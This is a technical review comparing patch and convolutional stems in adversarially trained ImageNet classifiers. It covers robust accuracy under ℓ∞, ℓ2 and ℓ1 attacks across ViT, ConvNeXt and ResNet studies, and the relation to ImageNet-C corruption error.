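Three studies compare stems in adversarially trained ImageNet networks. In the largest, stacks of small convolutions outperformed patch layers, most clearly against types of attack not used in training. None of the three reports error on ImageNet-C.

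### What the attacker may change

A 224×224 image has 150,528 colour values, which run from 0 to 1 here. The studies limit the attacker in three ways:

- An ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 lets every value change, but by no more than 4 of the 255 grey levels.
- An ℓ2 bound of 2 limits the square root of the summed squared changes.
- An ℓ1 bound of 75 limits the sum of the absolute changes, which is enough to turn 75 values from black to white.

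All the networks train against ℓ∞ attacks only. With network weights θ, images x, labels y, changes δ and training loss L, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Solving the inner maximisation exactly is impractical, so the attack approximates it in one to three steps. Each step moves the pixels in a direction that raises the loss, then brings them back within the bound if they have left it. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks shows whether the robustness extends to other kinds of attack.

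### Patch and convolutional stems in ViT and ConvNeXt

Naman Singh, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran the largest comparison, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They used a ViT-S with 16×16 patches, a ConvNeXt-T with 4×4 patches, and an isotropic ConvNeXt, which uses 16×16 patches like the ViT-S but processes the tokens with depthwise convolutions instead of attention. For the two networks with 16×16 patches, they adopted the convolutional stem of Xiao and colleagues, which has four 3×3 convolutions with stride 2. They used only two such convolutions for ConvNeXt-T because its stem shrinks the image just fourfold per side.

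The table gives results after 300 epochs of adversarial training. Each cell lists the patch stem's result, then the convolutional stem's. The test uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, on 5,000 validation images.

| Network | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ (trained on) | ℓ2 (unseen) | ℓ1 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 4.47, 4.60 | 72.4, 72.7 | 48.6, 49.5 | 38.0, 48.4 | 14.9, 24.5 |
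| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 4.29, 4.67 | 69.0, 70.2 | 44.2, 45.9 | 36.6, 49.2 | 14.9, 27.9 |
| ViT-S | 4.61, 4.99 | 69.2, 72.5 | 44.0, 48.1 | 37.5, 50.4 | 15.1, 26.7 |

The convolutional stem gained 0.9 to 4.1 points against ℓ∞ attacks, and about 10 to 13 points against the unseen attacks in all three networks. In ConvNeXt-T, clean accuracy hardly changed, so better classification of clean images cannot explain the gain against unseen attacks.

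The networks with convolutional stems started from weights that had gone through an extra round of ordinary training, which could have helped them. But the gains also appeared when every network started from random weights, though they were smaller for ViT-S.

Singh and colleagues kept every block when they changed the stem, so the new stem increases compute by 2.9% for ConvNeXt-T, 8.8% for the isotropic network and 8.1% for ViT-S. Comparing ViT-S with a larger ViT suggests how much accuracy the extra compute alone might add. After 50 epochs, a ViT-M with 74% more FLOPs than ViT-S had 8 points higher ℓ∞ accuracy. At that rate, 8.1% more compute would add about one point, while the new stem added 4.8 points on the same schedule. The estimate is rough because the two ViTs started from differently pretrained weights.

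The convolutional stem's advantage shrinks in bigger models. In ConvNeXt-B, the stem added 1.5 points against ℓ2 attacks, 1.1 against ℓ1 and nothing against ℓ∞. In ViT-B, it added 2.6 points against ℓ∞ and 2.2 against ℓ2 but lost 1.9 against ℓ1. InternImage, a convolutional network that has a convolutional stem by default, lost only 1.3 and 1.4 points against the unseen attacks when the researchers gave it a patch stem.

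### A ViT stem at equal clean accuracy

In ViT-S, clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so the main comparison does not separate the two. A smaller experiment on stem design comes closer to separating them. Each network in it trained for 50 epochs from pretrained weights, except for the new convolutional stems, which were randomly initialized.

| Stem of ViT-S | Output channels | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
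|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patches | 384 | 4.61 | 65.1 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| Four 3×3, stride 2 | 48, 96, 192, 384 | 4.99 | 68.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 27.0 |
| Four 3×3, stride 2 | 48, 48, 48, 384 | 4.71 | 64.8 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 28.3 |
| Two 7×7, stride 4 | 48, 384 | 4.78 | 64.5 | 40.3 | 46.2 | 32.3 |

The narrow stack of 3×3 convolutions uses only 2% more compute than the patch layer and has slightly lower clean accuracy, but it is 1.9 points better against ℓ∞ attacks, 7.9 against ℓ2 and 11.8 against ℓ1. It therefore keeps nearly half of the full stem's ℓ∞ gain and nearly all of its gain against the unseen attacks (ℓ2 and ℓ1). These are single runs, but the differences against unseen attacks are large.

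### Separate tests of stride and overlap

In *Robust Principles*, ShengYun Peng and colleagues tested stems on ResNet-50. Their preferred convolutional stem keeps the first 7×7 convolution but drops the max pool, so the network's first block does the second halving of the grid (postponed downsampling). They also tried patch layers with different windows and strides. The robust accuracies below were measured against a ten-step ℓ∞ attack, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

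| Stem of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.05 | 30.59 |
| Postponed downsampling | 57.08 | 33.08 |
| 4×4 window, stride 4 (patches) | 55.40 | 31.68 |
| 2×2 window, stride 2 (patches) | 56.38 | 31.91 |
| 4×4 window, stride 3 | 55.75 | 32.41 |
| 4×4 window, stride 2 | 56.58 | 32.83 |
| 4×4 window, stride 1 | 56.72 | 33.20 |

The convolutional stem beat the 4×4 patch stem by 1.4 points in robust accuracy and 1.7 in clean accuracy. Cutting the patches from 4×4 to 2×2, which reduces the stride without adding overlap, raised clean accuracy by 1.0 points but robust accuracy by only 0.2. Widening the window from 2×2 to 4×4 at stride 2, which adds only overlap, raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points and clean accuracy by 0.2. Repeated training of the original ResNet-50 gave a standard deviation of 0.15 points in robust accuracy, so the robustness gain from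 overlap is probably real, but the gain from the smaller stride may not be.

Peng and colleagues matched these networks on parameter count, at about 26 million, but not on FLOPs. Reducing the stride from 4 to 1 adds compute, which may account for part of the gain.

The stem also mattered less when combined with other changes. Postponing downsampling and widening the stem each added more than 1.0 points of robust accuracy alone, but together they added 1.0 points after the researchers had adjusted the network's depth and width.

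In ConvNeXt-T, overlap by itself had little effect. When Singh and colleagues replaced its 4×4 patches with a 7×7 window at the same stride of 4, accuracy against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks changed by at most 0.3 points, ℓ1 accuracy rose by 2.7 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Two strided convolutions helped more, provided the first window was small. ℓ2 accuracy was 38.1% with patches, and 38.8%, 44.2% and 47.8% with first windows of 7, 5 and 3 pixels. The difference between 5 and 3 pixels disappeared when both stems had ordinary training before adversarial training.

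### A 4×4 patch stem in ResNet-50

In an earlier workshop paper, *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein replaced ResNet-50's stem with ConvNeXt's patch stem and changed nothing else. They trained for only 16 epochs and tested on 1,000 images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| With patch stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
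| With GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| With patch stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |

The patch stem alone changed ℓ∞ accuracy by 0.7 points, which is within sampling error for 1,000 images, but it more than doubled accuracy against ℓ2 attacks. When the network used GELU, the patch stem also raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 3.8 points, so its effect depends on the rest of the network.

The paper gives the ℓ2 bound as 0.5, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 2. It lists an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from Bai and colleagues at 15.6%, which is close to the 18.2% that Singh and colleagues list for what appears to be the same network with a bound of 2. A bound of 0.5 should have given a much higher figure.

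Croce and Hein conjecture that patches help because each output depends on a small, separate set of pixels. For a change δ to d values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

so the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes of a change can differ by a factor of up to √d. That factor is 388 for the whole image and about 7 for the 48 values in a 4×4 patch. Training against ℓ∞ attacks should then carry over better to ℓ2 attacks. The later results count against the part of the conjecture about separate pixels, because stacks of overlapping convolutions did better still against ℓ2 attacks. Singh, Croce and Hein call the cause of the gain an open question.

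### Differences from the corruption results

In ordinary training, 16×16 patches cut the ResNets' ImageNet-C error by four to six points, while a convolutional stem barely reduced it. Under adversarial training, convolutional stems usually perform better than patch stems. RVT's convolutional embedding was chosen partly on an FGSM test, so it belongs with the adversarial evidence.

Patch size accounts for some of the disagreement. Neither ResNet study of adversarial training tried patches wider than 4 pixels, and 4×4 patches did not lower corruption error either. Switching to a 4×4 patch stem is the only stem change that both the corruption and adversarial training studies made in a ResNet. It left ℓ∞ accuracy within about a point of the original ResNet's, so only the ℓ2 result stands out. Adversarially training a ResNet with 8×8 or 16×16 patches would better test whether the benefit of large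 patches carries over.

The kind of disturbance matters too. The weakest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels, five times the largest change that the ℓ∞ attacker may make to any value. The attacker compensates by choosing every change to push in the same harmful direction. For a filter with weights $w_i$, the largest shift in the output from changes of up to ε is

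$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A filter that averages a k×k square has weights that add up to 1, so an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can shift its output by up to ε, however large the square is. Random noise averages out, and going from 4-pixel to 16-pixel patches would cut the standard deviation of the noise in the output to a quarter. This could explain why a benefit on random noise does not appear under ℓ∞ attack. It does not explain the ℓ2 results, because an ℓ2 attack can shift the same filter's output by at most 2/k. That bound favours large patches, yet ViT-S resisted ℓ2 attacks better without them.

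The training objective is the hardest explanation to test because it changes what every layer learns, but one result in *Robust Principles* points to it. In that study's adversarially trained ResNet-50, reducing the activation layers per block from three to one lowered robust accuracy from 30.4% to an average of 24.8%. Wang and colleagues, however, kept a single activation layer per block in the design that made their ResNets more robust to corruption. The two studies use different blocks, but the contrast suggests that findings about architecture do not transfer easily from one objective to the other.

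*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that adversarial training made models less robust to low-frequency corruptions such as reduced contrast.

### ImageNet-C scores of adversarially trained networks

There appear to be no ImageNet-C scores for a pair of adversarially trained networks that differ only in their stem. The closest figures come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which trained several architectures against ℓ∞ attacks with the same 4/255 bound. Its tables list 100 minus mCE, so the figures here are converted back to mCE.

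| Network | Stem | Ordinary training, clean and mCE | Adversarial training, clean and mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7×7 convolution, max pool | 75.9, 76.7 | 66.1, 84.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 7×7 convolution, max pool | 77.3, 70.4 | 70.4, 79.4 |
| ViT-S | 16×16 patches | 74.4, 68.0 | 70.2, 72.2 |
| ViT-B | 16×16 patches | 75.8, 65.7 | 73.4, 63.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 4×4 patches | 83.2, 49.5 | 76.1, 63.5 |
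| ConvNeXt-B | 4×4 patches | 83.8, 46.8 | 77.1, 61.2 |

Adversarial training raised mCE by 4 to 14 points in five of the six networks, as clean accuracy fell. In the sixth, ViT-B, mCE fell by 2.3 points even though clean accuracy dropped by 2.4 points. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) also reports the unexpected result that an adversarially trained transformer was not strongly robust to ImageNet-C. It cites conflicting evidence on whether the two kinds of robustness are independent, including a finding that this depends on the size of the ℓ∞ bound.

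Among the adversarially trained networks, ViT-S and ResNet-101 have nearly the same clean accuracy, but ViT-S has an mCE 7.2 points lower and uses about 4.6 billion FLOPs, against 7.9 billion for ResNet-101. The transformer with large patches thus keeps its lead over the ResNet under adversarial training, although the two networks differ in far more than the stem. The study attributes the robustness of modern networks to patches, larger kernels and fewer activation and normalisation layers, but it cannot test this claim because it compares whole architectures.

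The missing scores would take little work to obtain. Singh, Croce and Hein released their robust models publicly, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *OODRobustBench*, a benchmark that tests adversarially trained networks under 23 shifts in the input data and 6 unforeseen kinds of attack.
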